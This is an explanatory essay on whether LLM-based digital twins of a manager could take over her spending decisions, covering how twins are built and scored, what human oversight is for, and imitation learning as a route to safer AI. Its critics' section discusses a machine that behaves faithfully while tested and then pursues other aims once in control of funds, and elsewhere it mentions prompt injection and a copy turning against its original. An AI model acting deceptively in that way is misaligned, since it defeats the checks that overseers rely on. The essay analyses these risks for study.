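# Can a digital twin replace a human decision-maker, and how much human oversight would remain?

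## What a digital twin of a decision-maker is and what oversight is for

A digital twin of a decision-maker is a computer model built from data about one person and meant to answer or decide as that person would. Suppose a manager goes on leave for two weeks and her twin takes over her spending approvals. An engineer asks for $900 to attend a conference, someone wants a second monitor, and someone else files a late taxi receipt. The twin approves or refuses each request in her name, so nobody has to wait for her to come back. The manager is the twin's principal, the person it models and acts for.

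The case is only slightly ahead of current practice. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports on six workshops in which 13 managers and 10 workers wrote short fictions about "manager clone agents". Participants repeatedly included approving invoices and verifying expense claims among the jobs they would hand over, and one manager described such work as "high-frequency, low-risk, and rule-based". These agents were imaginary, but the paper also describes real systems, from video avatars of executives to small assistants that handle approvals or reports.

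The term comes from engineering, where a digital twin is a replica of a physical system used for simulation and monitoring. Engineers want the replica to be as exact as possible. In *From Role to Person*, a study of software agents that stand in for absent colleagues, Andersson and Elmqvist (2026) stress that their use of the term is very different. They count impersonation of a colleague as a failure and hold that a twin should never commit actions on the person's behalf. By that standard, the manager's twin already does too much, even if it chooses well.

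### How researchers build twins

The twins in current research start from a large language model, an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of the text it is given, called the prompt. A common method leaves the model unchanged and puts information about the person in the prompt. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) outlines a process in which researchers give someone a long survey, pass the transcript to the model, and ask it to predict that person's answers to questions they held back.

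Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built digital twins of 2,058 Americans, who each spent almost two and a half hours answering about 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning ability and attitudes to money. For each participant, the researchers compiled a record of every question the person saw, the options and the answer chosen. They removed the questions reserved for testing the twin, converted the rest to plain text and put it in the model's prompt. They then converted the model's output back into survey codes to compare it with the person's actual answers.

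The instruction that goes with the data can be short. The one in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) tells the model that it is "the Digital Twin of a specific human" and that the person's data are evidence about behaviour, "not … a script to copy". Some builders give the model the raw transcript, while others give it a written profile condensed from the transcript. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) tests versions of both.

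Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built digital twins of 1,052 American adults from interviews, from survey answers, and from the two together. An AI voice interviewer spent about two hours with each person, asking for their life story and their views on public questions. The transcripts were roughly 6,500 words per person.

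The alternative to prompting is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further so that the model itself changes, not just its prompt. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an openly available model on many participants' interviews, surveys and answers, rather than on one person's decisions, and then tested it on participants they had left out of the training. Such a model learns how people's accounts of themselves generally relate to their answers, but it still needs the new person's own material in its prompt.

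A manager's twin can be built from more than survey answers. According to Hu and colleagues, start-ups such as Delphi and Personal AI train avatars on leaders' speeches and meetings, and Andersson and Elmqvist point to a system that models its user from screen recordings and messages. For spending requests, the obvious material would be the manager's past approvals and refusals. The two large studies just described mostly test their twins on questionnaires and small experiments, and it isn't clear that success there carries over to decisions about real spending requests.

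### Partial twins and perfect twins

No prompt includes everything about a person, so *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every digital twin "by design a lossy representation." A partial twin matches its person on some kinds of decisions, or most of the time, but not in every case.

Those two kinds of partial match have different practical consequences. If the manager's twin is reliable on travel requests but not on equipment requests, she can handle equipment herself. If it gets one request in ten wrong with no visible pattern, reserving a category for herself doesn't help, because nobody knows which requests it will get wrong. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026), a conceptual paper on personality clones, proposes limiting the copy from the start. Its "delegate" is a copy confined to one task and a fixed lifespan, at the end of which it gives the person it was copied from a short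 report.

A perfect twin would make decisions that could replace the person's in any situation with no difference that matters, but people can disagree about which differences matter.

Suppose the $900 conference request is a borderline case for the manager. If it reached her on ten separate days, she would approve it on seven and refuse it on three, depending on what else she had dealt with. Suppose also that if she reviewed a year of her decisions, she would notice that the refusals fall on days when she is tired. She would disown them and say that junior engineers should get to go.

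A twin could be perfect in the sense that it always gives the answer she would give on that occasion. If she would refuse on Tuesday because she is tired, this same-answer twin refuses too. To do that, it would need information about whatever tipped her decision, such as a bad night or a run of overspends before lunch, and survey answers and interviews contain very little of this.

The twin could instead give each answer with the same probability as the original. If she approves about seven times in ten, so does this same-odds twin, though not necessarily on the same days. (Every same-answer twin is also a same-odds twin, but not the reverse.) Brunet argues that over long periods, matching her odds is the only sensible standard. A copy and its original live through different events and drift apart, much as the original herself would have turned out differently if her year had gone differently.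 He therefore considers it a category error to check the copy against what she actually did six months later. The copy should match the whole distribution of her possible responses, given her history and the situation. He calls this climate fidelity, by analogy with forecasters who cannot predict the weather on a distant date but can describe the climate.

Or the twin could give the answer that the manager would endorse after reflection. This reflective twin approves on all ten days, so on three of them it contradicts the decision she would actually make. Toubia and colleagues raise a related question when they ask whether to regard twins as "improved" humans or as models that also reproduce people's mistakes. The two questions differ because reflection need not lead to textbook rationality. The manager might think hard about a habit that an economist would call a bias and decide to keep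 it.

The same-odds twin best fits Brunet's criterion but agrees with the decision-maker least often. The same-answer twin agrees every time, and the reflective twin agrees on seven days in ten because she usually approves. If the same-odds twin's variation is independent of hers, it agrees only 58 per cent of the time. This is the sum of 0.7 × 0.7, for the days when both approve, and 0.3 × 0.3, for the days when both refuse.

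### The measures

Researchers mostly score twins on how well they agree with answers on record. For answers on a numerical scale, the usual figure is accuracy:

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute difference between person and twin ÷ range of the scale)

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scale from 1 to 7 on which the person answers 5 and the twin answers 6. The answers differ by 1 and the scale's range is 6, so accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. For a yes-or-no question, the same formula gives 1 for a match and 0 for a miss.

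This accuracy figure makes the predictions look better than they are. Peng and colleagues point out that if people's true answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that always predicts 0 has an accuracy of 0.5. By the same arithmetic, a model that always predicts 0.5 reaches 0.75 without using information about anyone.

A high individual-level correlation is harder to achieve this way. For a given question, this correlation measures how well the twins' answers reflect which people answer higher or lower than others. A value of 1 means the twins' and the people's answers rise and fall together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

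Suppose three managers rate the conference request 3, 4 and 5 on the scale from 1 to 7. If their twins answer 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is 1 but the accuracy is only 0.67. If the twins all answer 4, the accuracy rises to 0.89, but the twins do not distinguish the managers at all, and the correlation is undefined because the twins' answers don't vary. That 0.89 is nearly useless to someone who wants a twin of herself rather than of a generic manager. Present twins look much better on accuracy than on correlation.

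The two correlations are not comparable. Peng and colleagues compute theirs across people, one question at a time, while Park and colleagues, in their main analysis, compute theirs across questions, one person at a time. Nearly every manager approves a train ticket and refuses a first-class flight, so a model that captured only that general pattern would score well across questions for almost any manager.

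Test-retest consistency is how often, or how closely, people repeat their own answers when they are asked the same question later. Park and colleagues brought their participants back after two weeks, and Toubia and colleagues repeated 88 questions in a final round of their survey. If the manager rules on ten requests, then reviews them again two weeks later and gives the same ruling on eight, her consistency is 0.8.

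Dividing one figure by the other gives normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = the twin's accuracy ÷ the person's test-retest consistency

If the twin matches seven of the manager's ten original rulings and she repeats eight, its normalised accuracy is 0.7 ÷ 0.8, or 0.875. A value of 1.0 means the twin predicts her rulings as well as she repeats them.

Dividing a model's accuracy by the person's own repeat accuracy is fair in principle, since it seems wrong to fault a model for missing answers that the person would not have repeated. But the resulting normalised accuracy needs careful reading, because random guessing can score well and a model can score above 1.0. On the test questions in *Twin-2K-500*, random answers are 59 per cent accurate and people's own repeat answers 82 per cent, so a random guesser has a normalised accuracy of about 0.72. Brunet writes that a person's self-consistency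 limits any clone's fidelity, which is roughly but not exactly right. The manager who approves the borderline request seven times in ten repeats her own decision 58 per cent of the time. A model that always approves matches her 70 per cent of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 1.21, while a twin that approves at the same odds as she does gets exactly 1.0. Park and colleagues planned to report the ratio but now print the two raw figures side by side in their main text, which is probably better.

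None of these measures covers the reflective sense of "perfect", because the record contains only what people said on the day, not what they would stand by on reflection.

### What oversight is for

Human oversight is a person's power to check, correct, stop or take back a machine's decisions. It takes time, and a manager who reads every request herself might as well not have a twin. Whether the checking is worth the time depends on its purpose, and discussions of oversight easily confuse several purposes that a better twin would affect very differently.

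The obvious purpose of oversight is to catch two kinds of error. First, the twin may refuse a request that the manager would have approved, though such errors become less common as the twin improves. Second, the manager might herself have made a mistake, such as approving an invoice from a fraudulent supplier. A same-answer twin would make the same mistake because it inherits her blind spots along with her judgement, so someone other than the manager has to catch these errors.

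Spotting when a twin departs from its principal is also harder than it sounds. Andersson and Elmqvist describe a colleague who doubts something that a manager's twin told him while she was on leave. The twin may be misrepresenting the manager, the colleague may not know what she really thinks, or the language model may have malfunctioned. He can't tell which explanation is right, and the only person who can is the absent manager.

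Oversight also keeps authority and responsibility with a person. The company gave the budget to the manager, not to a model of her. If the engineer's request is refused, he can ask her for reasons, argue with her, or appeal to her boss, and if money disappears, she has to answer for it. In workshops run by Hu and colleagues, both managers and workers were anxious about accountability, and in some fields the law requires a person in this position. Oversight serves this purpose even when the twin decides correctly. If the manager never saw a refusal, no person with authority considered the engineer's case, even if she would have refused it in the same words.

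She arguably took responsibility when she switched the twin on, as people do when they sign a standing order at the bank. That argument seems fair for taxi receipts, but it is less convincing for a decision that could put someone out of work.

Another purpose of oversight is to let people revise their values. The manager formed her views on conference spending by looking at requests, and she may change them by looking at more. She might notice, for instance, that four refusals in a row have gone to the same new hire. A twin built on her answers from last year matches the views she held then. If she stops seeing requests, she loses the occasions on which she would have changed her mind. A very good twin might forecast some of those changes, but she would not yet have made them herself, and while she isn't seeing requests, nobody can tell a correct forecast from a model that has drifted.

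A more accurate twin directly helps with only one purpose of oversight, catching errors, and only with errors where the twin departs from the person it models. Accuracy may affect the other purposes indirectly, since people give authority more readily to something with a good record. But accuracy can't determine who should answer for a decision or whether a person's values should stay as they are.

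The forms of oversight differ in when the person gets involved. The manager can approve each decision before it takes effect, which is the tightest form but takes up most of the time the twin was meant to save. She can monitor decisions as they go through and stop a bad one, if payments leave the account slowly enough for her to step in. She can sample decisions afterwards, reading perhaps one in twenty when she gets back. Sampling can reveal patterns in the twin's behaviour, but it comes too late for any particular request unless the company can reverse the payment. Or she can set goals and limits beforehand (nothing above $1,000, train before plane, hold anything from a new supplier) and leave individual cases to the twin.

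How well each form of oversight works depends on its purpose. Sampling can help catch errors, but it does very little for an engineer who wanted a person to decide and whose refusal fell outside the sample. Setting limits lets the manager control policy but allows individual mistakes through. Approving every act seems to serve every purpose, provided she reads the requests, but if forty of them reach her phone at the beach, she may press "approve" without reading them. In practice a company would mix the forms, letting small sums through under limits and sampling them later, while holding large or unusual ones for her approval.

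There are roughly four views on how far a twin could take over from its principal. Some people think a model can come close enough to a person to stand in for her. Others think no model will ever fully match a person, so human review has to stay. A more practical group would accept an imperfect twin if it used deferral, which means handing a decision to its principal when it is unsure. Others think people must decide however accurate the twin is, because catching errors is not the only reason to involve them.

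## The case that a model can come close enough to stand in for a person

Optimists argue that if nobody can tell the twin's rulings from the manager's, replacing her with the twin should not change what happens next. When the manager approves the $900 conference request, the engineer books a flight and the company pays for it. If her twin approves the request in the same words, the engineer books the same flight. The argument doesn't require the twin to be conscious, or to be her in any deeper sense.

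*Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, an online essay, gives a very strict version of this case. It assumes that for any person there could be a machine whose outputs no detector can statistically tell from the person's. The detector may combine people and computers and use up to 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. It compares the machine's behaviour with the full range of behaviour from many copies of the person living through a year, some of them sleepy, distracted or slightly drunk. In the terms of the manager's example, this is a same-odds twin with an extremely high pass mark.

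The essay's author believes such machines are possible because the brain is a physical organ that turns inputs into outputs, and other hardware could compute whatever function it computes. The author also argues that noise in the brain is no obstacle, because a brain that couldn't correct most of its noise couldn't sustain a long train of thought. This reasoning makes an exact copy plausible in principle, but it doesn't show how to build one from emails, interviews or past approvals. The author accepts that building and checking the copies may take some more practical method.

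### Replacing people one at a time

The essay extends the argument to the whole world. It first considers replacing someone at the top, such as the president of the United States, with an accurate copy. This can't detectably change how the world turns out, because everyone else would then, in effect, have told the copy from the original, which the assumption rules out. The same reasoning applies to each further replacement, until copies hold every position with any control over events. The essay concludes that this world would have the same possible outcomes, with the same probabilities, as if people had kept running it.

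A commenter objected that copies of people would govern only as well as people do, and that human organisations already produce dictators, corruption and absurd projects. The author replied that matching the outcome people would have reached without AI would already be a great success, and that the copies could be of the best possible team rather than the people now in charge.

Each replacement is close to harmless by definition, since the assumption excludes any difference that the rest of the world could detect, but the combined effect of many replacements may not be. If one replacement changes the probability of an outcome by at most ε, then N replacements can change it by as much as N × ε. Suppose a company replaces 500 people, and each replacement changes the chance of a reckless acquisition by 0.1 percentage points. If every change is an increase, the chance rises by 50 points. The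 quirks of 500 different people partly cancel out, but twins that share one language model could well be biased in the same direction.

The essay avoids this problem by assuming copies so exact that even a very powerful detector finds nothing. No real company could check for that. To notice a change of 0.1 points around an even chance, an auditor would have to rerun the year roughly two million times with the original employee and two million times with the twin. (The essay's own detector may be too small as well. At a common rough estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second per brain, eight billion people would use about 2.5 × 10³² in a year. Raising the limit repairs the proof but makes the assumption stronger.)

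Another commenter compared the replacements to grains of sand added to a pile, which looks stable until it slips. The author replied that a group of copies would behave like sand from the same well-mixed batch, so any pile would behave within the normal range. This is right for exact copies, but it doesn't address twins that each differ slightly from the person they replace.

Finding no difference so far is also much weaker evidence than showing that the twin would match the person everywhere. If the manager's twin matches her on 300 requests in a row, she can be about 95 per cent confident that it would differ from her on fewer than one in a hundred requests of that kind. She has learned very little about how it would handle kinds of request that weren't among the 300, such as its first forged invoice.

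### Imitation as a route to safer AI

Some AI safety researchers are interested in copying people because they worry about systems that maximise a goal. Such a system looks for the action that scores highest, and if its designers got the goal slightly wrong, that action may be one that no sane person would take. Imitation learning instead trains a system on examples of what a person did. The system then does what that person would probably have done, so drastic actions should be about as rare as they are among people.

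Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, sketched a simple form of the idea in *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019). In his setup, a group of people in a house with a computer are shown images, videos and audio files, and respond at the keyboard. Their keystrokes count as actions, and everything between keystrokes counts as observation. A learning algorithm then searches a set of policies, meaning rules that turn past observations and actions into a next action, and picks the one most probable given the record. Once the designers are satisfied, they freeze it.

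Cohen assumes unlimited computation, which real designers would have to approximate. He also assumes that the set of candidate policies includes the household's true one, a condition called realizability. The result would be a copy of a group, though the designers could put only one person in the house. Cohen hoped that very many such copies, running much faster than people, could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI.

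Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine and reject the arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation, which training steadily discourages. They place the burden of proof on anyone who thinks training would fail so badly.

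*Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) favours imitation too, but starts from a thought experiment in which someone scans your brain and runs a copy on a computer, faster than the original. The copy is more capable than you are, but it still cares about your family and your causes. The author takes this as proof that a more capable agent can share a less capable one's aims, and suspects there is essentially no other. Without a scanner, a program could gradually learn the person from their behaviour and from neuroscience, until it amounted to an upload.

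In the post's training method, the learner predicts the person's actions with the help of rich recordings of their brain activity. At first this is too easy, because the learner can detect that the person has just made a choice, so the trainers supply older and older recordings as training goes on. With the manager, the learner might start with her brain activity from just before she clicks "approve" and end with activity from several minutes earlier, when it has to work out most of the decision itself.

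The author also insists on training the learner from scratch instead of adapting a huge existing model. That way, if the precautions prove too weak, the learner probably won't start much smarter than the person. Current digital twins don't meet this condition because they start from large language models.

### Guardian Angels

In *Guardian Angels* (2025), the writer Gwern Branwen proposes starting with a large language model and continuing to train it on one person for as long as that person uses it.

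Branwen complains that present chatbots don't learn from their users. If he spends an hour correcting one, the model stays the same and may repeat the mistake in the next session. In his design, every email, chat and correction changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, through a technique called dynamic evaluation. Mixing in a little general text keeps the model from losing other skills, such as coding. Branwen estimates that this training makes a model more than three times as expensive to run as one with fixed weights, and he advises designers to plan for a system that costs over $1,000 a month.

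The twin would also ask questions. Branwen argues that recordings of ordinary life soon stop adding information, because most days are predictable and people seldom do anything that reveals their deeper preferences. He would train several versions of the model and use their disagreements to find gaps in what the twin has learned. In a method he already uses for interviews, a language model drafts many questions, writes several possible answers to each, and then picks the question to ask. The manager's twin would learn nothing by asking whether she approves of train tickets, but it might learn a lot by asking whether a struggling new hire should get the last conference place ahead of the team's best engineer.

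This plan works only if a modest number of answers can describe a person well enough for the model to stand in for them. Branwen claims that it can, because the major differences between people, such as personality and moral values, take "perhaps kilobits of information" to encode. A kilobit is the information in a thousand yes-or-no answers, if each is equally likely to be yes or no whatever the others are. The estimate is low because the model already captures what people in general are like, so the answers need to supply only the differences.

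Branwen set out the evidence earlier, in *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* (2010). A full IQ test yields around 10 bits of information, and the score predicts a good deal about someone's education. Studies of biological twins attribute about half the variation in thousands of measured traits to genes. In 1986, Thomas Landauer estimated that everything an adult remembers amounts to roughly a billion bits, which would fit on an old memory stick. Branwen adds that some of the variation in people's answers is random. He doubts this randomness is part of their identity, so he wouldn't require a copy to reproduce it.

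The evidence is better for traits than for decisions. Thirty-three bits are enough to single out one person among eight billion, but they don't predict how she will decide on an invoice. The manager's ruling on the conference may depend on a promise she made to the engineer in March, which no personality test would reveal. Branwen grants that IQ and personality scores are far from enough to preserve someone's identity, and his twin would also train on emails and chat logs, where the promise might appear. The kilobits are a plausible measure of her general leanings, but capturing particulars like that promise would take much more information.

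Branwen writes that a twin that asks its principal when it is unsure can reach more than 99 per cent autonomy, but that 100 per cent would require solving the long-term problem of aligning AI. He cites theorems about learners that can question the person they imitate, but the 99 per cent figure is his own judgement, with no experiment behind it. The figure also seems to refer to how often the twin acts without asking, rather than how often it acts correctly.

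Even if the twin decided 99 per cent of requests itself, the manager might not get much time off. If she now handles 40 requests a week, her twin would bring her one question every two and a half weeks. But Branwen wants twins to make people 100 times as productive. At that volume, the twin would receive 4,000 requests a week and refer 40 to her, so she would decide as many cases as she does now, and they would be harder. Branwen hopes the questions will become rarer as the twin learns, settling at a few hard ones a day.

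Branwen planned to try the idea on himself in the summer of 2026, using a prototype model of under 100 billion parameters trained on about a gigabyte of text, much of it from chat logs and his website. He would give it a one-sentence topic and see whether it returned an essay he could publish unchanged. *Guardian Angels* reports no results. Even if the full system worked, he would expect to have about 160 minutes per essay for reading, criticism and spot checks. So the most detailed plan for a stand-in keeps a human reviewer, at least for work that goes out under the name of the person it stands in for.

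### Using a twin to watch other agents

Branwen also wants the twin to act as a guard. He describes a great-aunt who stopped trusting herself on the phone because of scams and had her daughter screen everything. He expects to need similar help before long, as AI-written fraud improves. His twin would read incoming messages before he did. It would also supervise the other AI agents that do most of the work, while he acted more like a company's board.

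Branwen speculates that prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, would be much harder against a twin than against a general-purpose assistant. Almost any instruction to an assistant could be legitimate for one of its many users. But a twin serves only one person, so if the manager has never had a reason to email her passwords to a stranger in Russia, a message telling the twin to do so looks wrong at once.

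*The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), describes a similar role for a twin, as an "Alignment Anchor" that would keep other agents true to the interests of a person or group. The twin would have to pass a "Volitional Turing Test" by making choices that the person it represents couldn't distinguish from her own. This is easier than fooling every possible detector, because the only judge is that person, who may accept a plausible decision that she wouldn't have made. The framework currently scores how well models predict the spread of survey answers within a group, such as young urban women in the United States. It doesn't yet run the Volitional Turing Test on individuals.

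A digital twin's mistakes arguably matter less when it checks agents than when it replaces the manager. It only has to flag purchases she would be unlikely to make, and a false alarm means she answers one question. Missed alarms are more serious, and if the twin and the agents run on the same language model, the same trick could work on all of them.

Branwen would let twins not only check other agents but also act for officials when events move too fast for people. Legislators' twins, for example, could hold an emergency debate at four in the morning and take part in the decision while the legislators sleep. He sees some hope of meaningful supervision if the twins don't flood officials with questions, or if the officials can catch up and correct errors before events have gone too far.

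### Copying the brain itself

Brain emulation would copy the mechanism that produces decisions instead of learning from the decisions. Branwen's 2010 essay reproduces estimates from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of how much storage this would take. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ connections. If modeling each neuron's firing is enough, the emulation would need 8 bytes per connection, or 8,000 terabytes, which Sandberg and Bostrom expected to be affordable on a million-dollar budget by 2019. If it also had to track proteins, it would need 10 million terabytes, which they expected to be affordable on the same budget by 2034.

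By comparison, typing at full speed through every waking hour of a lifetime would produce about 22 gigabytes of text. If a person's decisions depended on all 8,000 terabytes, no collection of writing could come close to capturing them. Branwen replies that most of that detail is redundant or common to everyone, as Landauer's much smaller figure for memory suggests.

Reading the wiring out of a brain and working out what each connection does is a bigger obstacle than storage. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of a whole adult fruit fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons, and researchers have used it to simulate parts of the fly's feeding and grooming behaviour. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about half a billion connections. By the roadmap's count, a human brain has around two million times as many. Researchers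 made both maps by cutting dead tissue into very thin slices, so the method can't be used to copy a living manager.

Nobody has emulated a human brain. For now, optimists can use emulation to argue that a faithful copy is possible, but not that any digital twin a company could install today can stand in for a person.

### What critics object to, and the replies

The main objection to the replacement argument is that a clever machine might notice when someone is testing it, behave exactly like the manager until it had control of the money, and then pursue some other aim. *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* answers that such a machine was never indistinguishable from the manager, so it fails the criterion of indistinguishability. A critic compared this answer to a bank that screens its tellers. If a teller passes the screening and then empties the vault, concluding that he must have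 failed doesn't help the bank, which needed the result before it trusted him with the money.

The critic seems right in practice, because the author's reply defends the theorem by defining "indistinguishable" in terms of all future behaviour, which nobody can observe in advance. The author also argues that training favours the simplest model that fits the data, and that the simplest model of a person would contain no hidden plans. The theorem can't establish that, because it is a claim about how machine learning works.

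The same dispute appears in the debate about imitation learning. David Krueger suggested that an imitator might learn superhuman planning, because a general planner may be simpler to represent than one with human limits. Cohen replied that the data would rule out such a model at once, since a superhuman planner would have done things that the people being imitated never did. Krueger called this a very good argument but thought a neural network might learn to plan suddenly and pick up the human limits only later, and that it would be dangerous in between. They disagree about whether real networks learn enough like Cohen's idealised algorithm, which weighs every candidate model against all the data, for his argument to apply.

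Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on AI risk for decades, has a related objection. He argues that anyone who can predict exactly what you will do must be smarter than you, so training a machine to predict you may produce something smarter than you, with its own aims. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* accepts this reasoning but proposes using brain data to avoid the problem. Prediction is harder than imitation mainly because people are partly unpredictable, so a predictor has to work out the odds of many possible actions. With enough brain data, a person's next action becomes nearly certain, and simulating the person is then about as good as any other way of predicting it.

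This reply depends on a very controlled setting. If the learner also has to predict the world around the manager, such as what the next email will contain, it again needs abilities she doesn't have. The author calls this the proposal's biggest obstacle and doesn't know how hard it would be to overcome. The author also suspects that imitation learning with very large neural networks isn't safe by default, a more cautious view than Cohen and Hutter's.

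In the same post, the author concedes that a copy of the manager would drift from her unless it kept studying her, and that it might turn against her if forced to work constantly for no reward. Even a perfect emulation could reasonably object to approving taxi receipts around the clock. The author answers that decent treatment would prevent most conflict, that people usually endorse the ways their values change, and that nearly every copy would care at least a little about its original. The author thinks the match could be almost perfect for some people but not all, so a company would need to know in advance whether its manager was one of them.

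Some evidence against Guardian Angels comes from Branwen himself. He has published millions of words, yet he finds current chatbots bad at imitating him. If so much text isn't enough, a few thousand bits from a manager may not be either. Branwen blames the training that companies use to turn language models into polite assistants, which he thinks suppresses their ability to sound like anyone else. He recalls that GPT-3, a much weaker model from 2020, seemed to understand him better than its successors do. If he is right, a model without the assistant training that kept learning from him should do much better with the same text. His prototype could show whether it does.

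## The case that no model will fully match a person, so review must stay

Sceptics expect that no twin will fully match its person, even if Branwen's prototype one day writes exactly as he does. They conclude that someone will always have to check the twin's work. Most of their arguments come from research on robots, machine learning and the philosophy of prediction, and some apply to the manager's twin much better than others.

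### Inputs the twin never receives

Suppose the manager hears over lunch that a supplier is about to go bankrupt. That afternoon she refuses to pay it in advance for 50 laptops. Her twin reads only the request forms, so it sees a normal order from a supplier she has always paid, and it approves. The argument assumes that her decisions depend on information the twin doesn't receive, and that the twin can't infer that information from what it does receive. If both assumptions are true, better training on the same inputs can't help.

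*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) shows why the second premise matters. In its example, a human driver reacts to car horns, and a self-driving car learns from him with cameras but no microphone. Each of three positions (ahead, behind and to the side) may be occupied by another car. The horn sounds when an odd number of the positions are occupied, and the right action is to react exactly when it sounds. With cameras covering all three positions, the self-driving car can work out when the horn is sounding, and it matches the driver perfectly. Without the side camera, any action it chooses is right only half the time, so its average score falls from 1 to 0.5.

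*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a general test for when an imitator can make up for missing inputs in a single decision. Roughly, the imitator must observe enough that it could learn nothing more about the outcome from the person's choice, apart from what the choice itself causes.

Sequences of decisions are harder to imitate. Kumor and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the demonstrator always succeeds but the imitator succeeds only half the time, even though the imitator sees everything the demonstrator uses for the second step. The demonstrator's first step depends on a fact the imitator can't see, and the second step works only in combination with the first. In other tasks, a later decision can cancel out an earlier mistake.

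The natural reply is to give the twin more inputs, since the lunchtime rumour may also appear in an email or a credit report. Better methods can also get more out of existing inputs. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses the earlier history of each recorded run to correct for things the expert saw and the imitator didn't, and for noise that neither saw. The method beat earlier ones on simulated control tasks, and the paper proves a limit on how far it can fall short of the expert.

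Limiting how far a digital twin falls short of a person still leaves a gap, and some of the information a person uses doesn't exist until she looks for it. For example, if a hotel receipt seems odd, a manager calls the hotel, and no archive of her emails contains what the hotel would have told her.

### Actions the twin can't copy

The twin may not be able to ring the hotel at all. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, discusses this kind of mismatch in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. He thinks missing abilities are a more serious problem for imitation than missing inputs, because a machine that lacks some of the person's inputs can still predict what the person would do given only what the machine can see. In the driving example, that would produce a car that reacts as often as the driver does, but at the wrong moments.

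His example is a robot learning to stack blocks from a human. The human stacks them in about three seconds 95 per cent of the time and knocks them over the other 5 per cent. The robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the human does. Since the human never stacks slowly, the robot matches something the human does only when it knocks the blocks over. By several natural measures of resemblance, the robot therefore imitates the human most closely if it fails every time.

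The manager's twin could go wrong in the same way. Suppose she approves 95 per cent of invoices, each after phoning the supplier, and refuses the rest on sight. A twin that can't make phone calls can reproduce only the refusals, so the closest match to her behaviour is to refuse every invoice. She would much rather it did something she never does, such as emailing the supplier and waiting for an answer.

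Christiano concludes that imitation doesn't guarantee that a machine will never do anything its user wouldn't do, and that users shouldn't want that guarantee anyway. Trying to fix this by scoring the machine on its results, or on how well a person rates its actions, brings back the maximising that imitation was meant to avoid.

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* suggests that the person could adapt to the machine instead. An evaluator program tries to tell the person's work from the AI's. The AI tries to pass for the person, and the person tries to pass for the AI while still doing the job properly. The manager might email instead of phoning, so that her twin has a routine it can learn. The drawback is that the AI can learn only what both of them can do in the same way, so it would learn no way of moving if the person could only walk and the AI could only crawl.

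Christiano's plan keeps some human review. Most of the AI's actions would go ahead, but sometimes, either at random or when another system flagged a possible mistake, the process would stop while a person worked out what to do without seeing the AI's answer.

This mismatch hardly matters when a decision consists only of clicking "approve" or "refuse", which the twin can also do, but it does matter when part of the manager's judgement lies in what she does before she clicks.

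### Many models fit the same record

A twin that received every input would still have to learn from a limited number of past decisions. Suppose the manager has approved every request under $1,000 and refused every larger one. By coincidence, all the smaller requests came from teams with money left, and all the larger ones came from teams that had overspent. One model of her learns a price limit, and another learns to check the team's budget. Both fit her record perfectly, but the first would approve a $900 request from an overspent team and the second would refuse it.

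An enormous number of models can fit the same record of a manager's decisions. If twenty yes-or-no facts describe each request, there are 2²⁰ possible kinds of request, or about 1.05 million. A manager who has ruled on 1,000 kinds has left more than a million undecided. For each of those, some models that fit her record will give one answer and others will give the opposite.

Most of those rules are absurd, and a learner that favours simple rules will discard them. A language model's training also gives it a good starting estimate of how managers generally behave. The twin can then ask about cases where the remaining rules predict different decisions, as Branwen proposes. So the underdetermination of behaviour looks like a practical problem that more data and sensible assumptions can reduce.

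Inferring what she wants is much harder. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into two parts. A reward function, R, describes what she values, and a planner, p, turns those values into behaviour, with all her biases and lapses included. Her policy, π, is what she does in every situation:

p(R) = π

Even if an observer knew a person's policy π completely, meaning what she would do in every situation, and so could learn nothing more by watching her, every possible reward function R would still fit. For any R, there is a planner, a way of turning goals into actions, that would produce her actual behaviour.

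If a manager refuses conference requests when she is tired, three different accounts of what she wants predict the same decisions. She may want junior engineers to go, but fatigue gets in the way. She may want exactly what she does, including the refusals, and carry it out without error. Or she may want the opposite of everything she does and always fail to get it.

People naturally prefer the first account, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations wouldn't pick it out. The other two accounts need little more than a description of her behaviour, while the first also has to specify which parts of that behaviour are mistakes. An account with the first one's goals reversed is about as simple as the first. (The argument assumes a reasonable way of measuring simplicity, since an artificial computer language could make any account look short.) The ambiguity matters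 because, whatever an AI does on her behalf, some goal that fits her behaviour would make its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

The same-answer twin and the same-odds twin avoid this part of the problem because they only copy her behaviour. They need only π, and they can refuse on tired days without a theory of why she does. The reflective twin can't avoid it, because it has to identify those refusals as mistakes. Pure copies still face the earlier difficulty of extending a limited record to new cases, where an account of what she was trying to achieve would be very useful.

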